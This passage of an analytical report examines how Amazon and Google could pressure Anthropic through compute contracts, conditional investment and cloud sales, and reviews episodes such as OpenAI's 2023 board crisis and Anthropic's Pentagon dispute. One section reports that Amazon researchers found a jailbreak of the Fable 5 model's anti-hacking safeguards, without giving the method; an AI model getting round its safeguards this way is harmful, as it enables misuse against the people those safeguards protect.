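The FTC staff found one piece of evidence that the effect can occur. Executives at one of the three cloud companies had agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to spend twice on generative AI, given what the company had already invested in its partner. The staff did not name the company, and avoiding duplicate spending is not necessarily harmful. But the executives were deciding how much to invest in their own competing models, and they could do that without a vote at their partner.

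## Leverage through computing power, cloud sales and conditional money

Amazon and Google can affect Anthropic's business without using their shares. They supply much of its computing power, sell Claude to their own customers and have promised Anthropic money on certain conditions. Each role gives them some leverage, meaning they could make Anthropic worse off if it refused something they wanted. The amount of leverage depends on how badly Anthropic needs what they provide, whether the contract lets them withhold it or raise its price, and how much they would lose by doing so compared with what they could gain.

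### The computing contracts

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. Google's minimum rose by about $10 billion between the September draft of the prospectus and the amendment of 2 November. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Hindustan Times reports that this estimate covers other TPU providers too, although some summaries treat the whole $150 billion as money for Google.

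Spread evenly, the two minimums come to about $11 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing from all its suppliers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Together, the minimums are about one and a half times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at that rate.

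The table uses Tom's Hardware's account of each contract in the October filing. Newer figures come from Sean and from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, a Brazilian comparison of the October and November filings.

| Supplier | Chips | Commitment | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
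| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125bn–$150bn (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not reported |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Broadcom | TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
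| Microsoft | Nvidia | $47.2bn–$49.2bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after an unfixed material breach, or for capacity that Microsoft does not deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Yes for $34.9bn of it, because Lambda did not secure a building in time |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20bn | From 2027 | Only after an unfixed material breach by AMD |

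TPUs, the chips that Google designs, are the largest item in Anthropic's planned spending. The Google contract, the Broadcom leases and the estimated later purchases add up to between $407 billion and $433 billion. That is about two-fifths of Anthropic's long-term commitments, which Mint puts at $900.9 billion plus $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed dollar amounts. Google has less power over the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel those leases unless the other defaults, and published accounts describe no right for Google to end them.

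### What take-or-pay terms do to each side

The Amazon and Google contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic pays for a minimum amount of service even if it uses less. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes the rule for Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon contract has a similar clause. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion and get nothing for it. Published accounts do not show whether the companies measure the shortfall every year or only at the end. If they measure it every year, one year of low use could be expensive even if Anthropic made up the difference later.

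These terms can influence Anthropic's choices without Amazon asking for anything. Suppose Anthropic expects to fall short of its Amazon minimum and has a job that would cost $1 billion on Amazon's chips. Another supplier offers to do it for $600 million. Normally Anthropic would save $400 million by switching. But because it is short of the minimum, it would still owe Amazon the $1 billion, so switching would cost an extra $600 million.

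This effect is probably weak for now, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and is likely to use everything it has ordered. It would matter if growth slowed, which is also when Anthropic would most want to cut costs.

The contracts restrict the suppliers too. Sean points out that suppliers are paid only as they deliver capacity, so Amazon earns nothing from chips it withholds. Openly refusing to deliver would be an expensive way to pressure Anthropic, because if Amazon did not fix the breach, Anthropic could leave and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion.

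Slow delivery would be safer for the supplier. A delay of a few weeks might not be a material breach, and the supplier has time to fix even a serious breach before Anthropic can leave. Anthropic may also be exposed on price. The minimums are in dollars, so if a supplier could raise its prices, Anthropic would get less computing power for the same money. Anthropic redacted the chip prices from the contracts it filed, and published accounts do not report whether either company may change those prices during the term.

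### Capacity beyond the contracts

Amazon and Google have more freedom over capacity they have not yet promised. Anthropic will probably need some of it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". When it runs short, it buys extra computing power quickly, usually at a higher price per unit.

The third quarter of 2026 shows how expensive this can be. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing and had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the two quarters, so Anthropic may well have been right to buy the computing. But a supplier that offered the same capacity earlier and on ordinary terms would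 have saved Anthropic a good deal of money, and one that refused would have forced it to give up either profit or customers.

If a supplier delivered less computing power than expected, Anthropic could keep serving customers by slowing its research. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use, which run on the same pool of chips. Anthropic's revenue would hold up for a while, but its next model would arrive later, which could benefit Google and Amazon because both sell competing models.

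While chips are scarce, refusing to sell Anthropic extra capacity would cost a supplier little. Google could sell the same TPUs to another customer or use them for Gemini. Google therefore probably has more leverage over Anthropic's next order than over the one already signed.

### The cost of changing chips

Anthropic runs Claude on four kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and the graphics processors of Nvidia and AMD. In its prospectus it warns that moving work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient, according to Hindustan Times. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, which any of these chips can store. Most of the difficulty lies in making the chips work on those numbers quickly and reliably:

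1. Engineers rewrite the parts of the software that do most of the arithmetic, because each kind of chip has its own instructions.
2. They divide the model among the new chips, which have different amounts of memory and different connections between them.
3. They check that the model behaves as before, since chips can round numbers differently and small errors can build up.
4. Anthropic finds enough of the new chips, all in suitable data centres.
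5. It moves customers or training runs across without long interruptions.

Anthropic already uses all four kinds of chip, so it has done much of the engineering needed to move work between them. It can probably move some customer traffic fairly easily. A half-finished training run is harder to move, because it uses thousands of chips working together and software that engineers have tuned for those chips.

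Finding free capacity may be the bigger obstacle. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all four kinds of chip and, Anthropic says, has at times been unable to meet demand. If Google cut back its deliveries, Anthropic might have to wait for Nvidia's chips even if its software already ran on them.

SpaceXAI is the largest supplier Anthropic can leave at short notice. Once the first contract periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then leave if it finds cheaper capacity, but SpaceXAI, which also develops competing models, could withdraw as well. Anthropic's long contracts with Amazon and Google reduce its flexibility but protect it from a sudden loss of capacity.

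### Who decides whether the conditions are met

Amazon has up to $15 billion left to invest, in tranches of $5 billion. Summaries of the original $20 billion promise often mention commercial milestones, but accounts of the filings describe milestones for computing capacity and disagree about who has to meet them. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic does, while Cape Fear Advisors, using Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity.

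If Amazon has to deliver the capacity, a delay on its side would hold up both Anthropic's chips and the $5 billion. The facility expires in May 2029, so a long enough delay could cancel a tranche. If Anthropic instead has to use the capacity, it has more control over when the money arrives.

Published accounts do not identify who certifies a milestone. If Amazon certifies its own deliveries, it controls both the work and the evidence of it. Contracts often avoid this by letting the buyer test the equipment or by appointing an independent engineer. Nscale's contract with Anthropic takes the first approach, since Anthropic pays only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Amazon's contract may work the same way, but Anthropic redacted the units of capacity that trigger each tranche, and there is no public example to learn from.

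Amazon may not have paid anything under the milestones yet. Cape Fear also found that Amazon had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. That option and a $15 billion facility would add up to the $20 billion Amazon promised in April. If Amazon then used the option, that would explain why $15 billion was left in October.

Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets, as Rijo found in the contracts. It has less room to dispute whether Anthropic met a target, because Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts and an auditor checks the annual ones. The definition of revenue could still matter, because Anthropic's reported revenue includes the fees that cloud companies keep from sales of Claude, and a target that excluded those fees would be harder to reach. Google's discretion seems to be mainly over whether to insist on a target at all.

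Google has less conditional money left to provide than earlier accounts suggested. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google had $20 billion of conditional financing left before the listing and that its $10 billion share purchase halved this. If Google lent the remaining $10 billion and later converted the loan at $83 a share, its stake would rise from about 13.4% to 14.2%, still below its 14.99% cap. Google can waive the cap, according to Hindustan Times.

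The chip company AMD made a similar exchange. It had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as it delivered chips and Anthropic deployed them, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing. Together, Google and AMD turned $12.5 billion of conditional promises into cash that they can no longer withhold from Anthropic.

Apart from its own investment, Google has leverage through the loans that finance the TPUs Anthropic leases. Lenders have to judge whether Anthropic will keep paying rent for years, and it has only a short record of steady income. Epoch AI explains that Google and Broadcom help to reassure these lenders. Cape Fear describes one arrangement in which a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion. If Google or Broadcom refused to support a future deal of this kind, lenders might charge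 Anthropic more or decline to take part. But both companies earn money when more TPUs go into use, so a refusal would also reduce their own sales.

A problem with one partner could reduce Anthropic's funding from the other. If Amazon delivered computing capacity six months late, Anthropic could serve fewer customers, its revenue would grow more slowly, and it might miss a target that Google had set. It could then lose funding from both investors.

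### Sales through the two clouds

In 2025 about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 47%, came through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to Business Standard. Amazon and Google billed the customers, kept a fee and passed on the rest. The fees came to roughly $351 million, about 16 cents for each dollar of sales. In the first half of 2026 the share sold through cloud providers was 48%, but that figure also includes Microsoft.

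Amazon or Google could promote its own models more heavily, ask for a higher fee, or stop selling Claude. Published accounts mention no contract term that forbids them from promoting their own models over Claude, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could do so. The contracts probably fix the fees for some period, but neither that period nor the notice required to end the sales agreement is public.

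Anthropic would not lose all of these sales if the clouds stopped offering Claude, since it also sells directly. If the clouds keep a fraction *f* of each dollar, Anthropic receives 1 − *f*, but it keeps the whole dollar when it sells directly. It would therefore roughly break even if customers responsible for a fraction 1 − *f* of the cloud sales moved to buying directly. With a fee of 16%, that is 84% of those sales.

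This leaves out the cost of finding and supporting direct customers, which would raise the required fraction, and the computing Anthropic would save on customers who left, which would lower it. Anthropic might struggle to keep 84%. Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud because they already have an account and an approved contract there, and some have promised to spend a set amount there each year. They can also switch to another model on the same service without changing supplier. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time.

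The fees seem to have grown faster than the sales. Anthropic paid its channel partners at least $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, while sales through the three clouds came to about $7.8 billion. If the clouds received all of the $2.7 billion, their fee would have been about 35 cents on the dollar, more than double the rate for 2025. The true figure is lower, because the $2.7 billion also covers other partners, which the published accounts do not separate out. Even a real increase would have several possible explanations, such as a different mix of customers or terms that Anthropic agreed to in return for more sales. Still, for anyone worried about the clouds' bargaining power, these fees are the figure in the prospectus that most deserves a closer look.

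Selling through the clouds also gives competitors useful information. Anthropic warns that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Amazon could see what a large customer pays for Claude and offer its own model for slightly less. It would lose the fee on that sale but keep all the revenue from its own model.

### The conflict warnings in the prospectus

According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledges that relying on so few partners could create "conflicts of interest" and reduce its access to computing power. The cloud providers' knowledge of Anthropic's prices could affect how they allocate capacity. CNA quotes warnings that the partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's and that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its computing power. Hindustan Times reports that these relationships have attracted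 antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mint counts 88 risk factors in Anthropic's filing. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Amazon or Google plans to do any of these things, but better evidence that Anthropic's lawyers did not think the contracts ruled them out, since it would be odd to warn that Amazon might reduce or reprice Anthropic's capacity if Amazon had no way to do so.

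Anthropic also presents the relationships as an advantage, because the cloud providers' sales staff reach customers that it could not easily reach alone. The relationships can be both an advantage to Anthropic and a source of leverage over it, because the better the providers are at selling Claude, the more Anthropic has to lose if they stop.

### Anthropic's bargaining position

Money is now the weakest of the three levers. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing. Together that is about $249 billion, not counting what it earned or spent in between. The $25 billion that Amazon and Google can still withhold is about a tenth of that total. In 2023, when Anthropic had very little revenue, a delayed payment from Amazon could have been a serious threat.

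If revenue only covered Anthropic's other costs, its cash would pay for its computing commitments until about spring 2029. About $70.7 billion of these commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about half of the $900.9 billion total falls due by the end of 2030, which implies about $117 billion a year from late 2027. When the cash ran out, Anthropic would need new investors or lenders, and those with the most chips to offer would again be in a strong bargaining position. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards Anthropic's chip rent, but at 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash.

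Anthropic can also make its suppliers compete when it buys new capacity. In April it named Amazon's cloud as its main provider for training and other critical work, according to Hindustan Times, but it has promised Google more money over fewer years. Amazon therefore has reason to offer good terms if it wants to keep that position. Anthropic is also becoming less dependent on cloud companies in general. It has begun to lease chips and data centres directly, including a campus of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which Cape Fear found in the filings of its owner, TeraWulf. TeraWulf expects to deliver the campus between late 2027 and early 2028, so Anthropic can't rely on it in a dispute before then.

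Amazon and Google also need Anthropic's business. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic had promised Google $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of the revenue backlog Google had disclosed. A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services not yet delivered. The claim came from one unnamed source, and the amount is well above the firm minimum of $121.3 billion in the prospectus, perhaps because it includes some of the estimated TPU purchases. That minimum alone would be about a quarter of Google's backlog. Amazon's $110 billion contract is about 30% of the $364 billion cloud backlog that The Decoder reported for early 2026. If Anthropic could not pay, investors would doubt a large part of both companies' expected growth.

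Some of Amazon's equipment would be hard to reuse quickly. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon built its Rainier data centre campus to train and run Anthropic's models. If Anthropic left, Amazon would have to find other customers willing to use its Trainium chips on that scale.

Their shares give both companies another reason for restraint. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offering price, of which roughly $260 billion was a gain on paper. Amazon's whole interest, including its unconverted notes, was worth about $289 billion. A 4% fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore cost Amazon about as much as a year's average revenue from the minimum contract, and a threat that seriously damaged Anthropic would cost it far more.

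Amazon's and Google's shares discourage them from ruining Anthropic, but not from charging it more. If Google raised its prices so that Anthropic paid $1 billion more a year, Anthropic would lose $1 billion of profit. Google would bear about $134 million of that loss through its 13.4% stake and still be about $866 million better off. With all its notes converted, Amazon would own about 23.3% of Anthropic and would gain about $767 million from the same increase. These figures assume that Anthropic keeps buying the same amount and that investors value a dollar of profit equally at each company.

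### Signs that anyone has used the leverage

Contracts establish what Amazon and Google can do, but they don't show whether either company has done it. Zinner points out that the suppliers' rights over financing, delivery milestones and unpaid rent are not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepted in 2024 that dependence on a supplier can create material influence, but found no sign of such influence in Google's case.

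A shortage of chips and fast-growing demand explain the growth of Anthropic's contracts since then. Anthropic has promised more than $230 billion to its two largest outside shareholders, which have paid it more than $40 billion, but it has also made very large commitments to SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, which have no comparable stakes. Pressure from shareholders could therefore explain only some of these contracts.

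Better evidence would connect a particular threat to a particular decision. Examples would be an email in which Google offered earlier delivery if Anthropic dropped a product, or records showing that Amazon delivered chips late to Anthropic but on time to its own AI teams. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must promptly report signing, substantially changing or ending a major contract outside its ordinary business. Investors could learn of a broken agreement that way, but probably not of a threat that worked, because the contract would stay in place.

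## Episodes that tested investors without votes

Several public disputes at AI companies are better evidence of how a large investor behaves when it cares about a decision but has no vote on it. The best documented took place at OpenAI in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic fought the US defence department, and the government forced it to withdraw its newest models.

### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

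By 2023 Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion in return for a share of the profits of its commercial subsidiary. A non-profit board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, so Microsoft had neither a vote nor a seat. The crisis over Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, lasted five days:

1. On Friday 17 November the board removed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of this only minutes before the public did.
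2. Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive.
3. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
4. On Monday almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to their letter, Microsoft had promised that there would be jobs for everyone.
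5. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three, which included only one of the old directors.

Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to quit credible, so the directors risked being left with almost no staff. Hundreds of people would normally struggle to find similar work together at short notice, but Microsoft had the money and chips to employ them all. It also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of their work there.

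Microsoft could also have used its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Semafor reported that weekend that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, with much of it due as computing power instead of cash. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold any of this, and Nadella said he still wanted to work with OpenAI, but the directors knew that OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres.

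Microsoft's offer and Altman's return were both public, so the evidence for them is very good, but it is harder to judge how much the offer mattered. Employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which his dismissal had put in doubt. Microsoft's influence also went beyond the offer. Messages unsealed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show Altman and Microsoft executives discussing candidates for the new board. The offer was probably important, but it worked only because the staff already wanted to leave.

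At the end of November OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its new board. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, writing that the board had made so much progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, and Apple, which had reportedly been about to take a similar seat, did not. Antitrust concerns probably contributed, although Microsoft did not mention them. The seat was also less valuable than it had seemed in November, since Microsoft had achieved what it wanted without one.

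In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but not control of its commercial policy. It had made no such finding about Google or Amazon.

Amazon and Google are in a weaker position at Anthropic than Microsoft was at OpenAI. Anthropic has several other suppliers of computing power and plenty of cash. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have a licence that would let it carry on Anthropic's research. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the general vote, whereas Altman had no such voting power at OpenAI.

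The job offer is the part of Microsoft's approach that Amazon or Google could most easily copy, because it does not depend on shares or votes. Both made similar hires in 2024, when Amazon recruited the founders of the start-up Adept and Google recruited those of Character.AI. Each also paid to license the start-up's technology. If the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff objected, either company could offer them jobs. But it would be taking staff from a company in which it owned a very large stake, and the other investor would have a strong reason to help Anthropic keep them.

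### The dispute over military uses of Claude

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to handle classified information for the US defence department, through a deal with Amazon's cloud service. By early 2026 it had a defence contract worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. It supplied Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial version but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, insisted on "all lawful uses", according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*.

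At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree. The government can use this label to keep a supplier out of defence contracts, and had never before applied it to an American company. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

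Hegseth claimed that government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in every part of their business. Anthropic replied that the law covered only defence contracts. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so under Hegseth's reading they might have had to choose between that business and selling Claude.

Neither Amazon nor Google publicly took Anthropic's side. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, declined to defend Anthropic when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people briefed on the meeting. Amazon declined to comment. Investors may stay silent for reasons other than disapproval. One told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, and another feared that speaking up would make the administration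 angrier.

Both companies gave Anthropic some indirect support through trade associations. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, wrote on 4 March, without naming Anthropic, that it was concerned about the designation being used in a procurement dispute. Groups representing Google and Apple urged Trump to reconsider, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). Later, TechNet and three other associations filed a court brief about the harm to the technology industry. A company can object through a trade association without signing its own name, so these letters are only weak evidence of what Jassy or Google's leaders thought.

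Amazon and Google kept selling Claude to other customers. In early March a Google spokesperson said the company understood that the designation did not prevent it from working with Anthropic on "non-defense related projects" (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Amazon continued to offer Claude through its ordinary cloud and through GovCloud, its service for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

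Amazon told Reuters that it was helping customers move defence work to other models on its cloud, as Lamba (2026) reported in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others*. Amazon could therefore obey the order at little cost, because it could keep the defence customers that Anthropic lost.

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gives the best account of the private discussions, based on seven people with knowledge of them. Amodei had discussed the dispute with several large investors and partners, including Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were also in touch with Anthropic's executives, and some investors contacted people they knew in the administration. The investors supported Anthropic but wanted a settlement, and some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials. One person called it "an ego and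 diplomacy problem". Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

Anthropic's investors did not agree about its standoff with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports conflicting opinions from six of them. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought it was right even if it cost the company money. Most of the six were small holders among roughly 270 investors, and Mathews expected the largest investors to matter more.

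Amazon had two obvious sources of influence: it hosted Claude for defence customers, and Jassy could speak to both Amodei and Hegseth. He spoke to both, but the reports do not reveal whether he asked Amodei for anything. They mention no similar conversation with Google. Amazon could have threatened to stop selling Claude altogether, which would have put far more pressure on Anthropic than losing the defence contract did, but no report suggests that it made this threat.

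Anthropic kept its two restrictions, although some investors clearly wanted a compromise and holding out was expensive. Anthropic has claimed that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal is fairly good evidence that investors could not simply make it give way, but weaker evidence about Amazon or Google specifically, since neither is known to have pressed Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms.

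### What the courts decided

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
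| Main reason | The designation was retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Anthropic could restrict functions that the Pentagon considered necessary |
| Next step | No further action reported by 12 October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; the government opposed it on 18 November |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it the chance to respond before losing business, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The government had already appealed against a temporary injunction she granted in March, but that appeal was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

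The Washington judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other designation. They ruled that under FASCSA a supplier can be a risk even if its intentions are good. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that this reading could extend a law against hostile foreign suppliers to every government contractor.

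The loss in Washington matters more to Amazon and Google because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the restrictions as still in force. But the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, so the two companies can still sell it there and to private customers. By late November the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In its latest filing, the government argued that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

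### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon had a much more visible effect on Anthropic, without using its shares or its contracts. On 9 June Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a general-use version of its powerful Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against helping hackers. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a set of prompts that gets a model to give information its safeguards should block, and reported it to Anthropic.

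*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that two days after the launch, Jassy raised the problem with White House officials on a call about another subject, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. It then banned the company from providing them to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. They stayed off for 18 days, after which Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

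Amazon's influence came from its access to officials who trusted its technical judgment. The limits on its votes and its ownership cap did not affect that access. Amazon had no director's duties to Anthropic, so it could speak to officials unless a confidentiality agreement covered what it knew.

The reports agree that Jassy raised concerns but rely mostly on unnamed sources, and they differ on two important points:

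- **Who started the conversation.** Herrera and Nolan's sources, who were familiar with Amazon, described a chance remark on a scheduled call. A source quoted by Politico claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*.
- **How much Amazon's warning mattered.** At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The National Security Agency had been pushing for export controls even before the launch.

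Amazon's motive is also unclear. It said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks. Profit seems an unlikely motive. Although Amazon competes with Anthropic and might have gained from its trouble, its interest in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion that month, and it sold Claude to its own customers. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models, which suggests a genuine concern about security. Even if he never expected a ban, Amazon helped to get a model withdrawn when, as a shareholder, it had no say over the model's release.

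The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had found software flaws by asking the kind of questions a computer system's defenders would ask. Amazon may therefore have given officials accurate information that they interpreted too harshly. Amazon had no control over the government's decision after speaking to officials, so the episode is much stronger evidence that Amazon can affect Anthropic than that Amazon can direct it.

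### The training pauses and the call to slow down

Anthropic's safety decisions later in 2026 might seem a better test, because the company made them itself. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a 31 August post, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation.

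Reports on these decisions include reactions from competitors such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but no objection or support from Amazon or Google as shareholders. The two companies could easily have expressed their views in private correspondence.

Neither decision gave Amazon or Google a strong reason to object. A pause of a few weeks in part of Anthropic's training would hardly affect their investments, and Anthropic still had to pay its minimum cloud bills. Google might have gained a little time for its own models. The call for a slower pace did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a promise to accept the evaluators but do the rest only once the whole industry agrees.

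A longer pause would be a real test for Amazon and Google. The version of Anthropic's safety policy in force since July 2026 keeps the company "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems". If Anthropic stopped training its best model for a year while OpenAI continued, Amazon and Google could lose billions on their shares and sell Anthropic much less computing power beyond the minimums. Nobody knows how they would respond, because Anthropic has not tried such a pause.

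### Why silence proves little

Private pressure usually becomes public only if someone who knows about it talks. The Pentagon dispute was already in the news and involved many investors, so Reuters could find seven people to describe the discussions. If Jassy or a Google executive called Amodei about a training pause, perhaps only a handful of people would know, and most would have good reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and companies and their large investors are usually careful about what they say during such preparations.

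The lack of a public report that Amazon or Google objected to a decision is only weak evidence that neither did. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance that one of the two companies objected and a 20% chance that such an objection would become public. The chance of an objection that stays secret is then 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, and the chance of no objection is 70%. If no report appears, the probability that someone objected falls only from 30% to 24 ÷ 94, or about 26%.

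Even complete records might not show what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people change a plan because they expect others to object. If Amodei thought a six-month pause would make Google less willing to sell Anthropic extra chips, he might propose six weeks instead. Google would then have influenced the decision without sending a message or even knowing about the longer plan.

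Anthropic may have anticipated pressure from investors when it wrote its prospectus, though probably not from Amazon or Google. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may have chosen that tone to reassure people who were about to buy its shares. But its lawyers may have preferred cautious language, or its leaders may be less willing to make those sacrifices than their admirers suppose. The prospectus alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.
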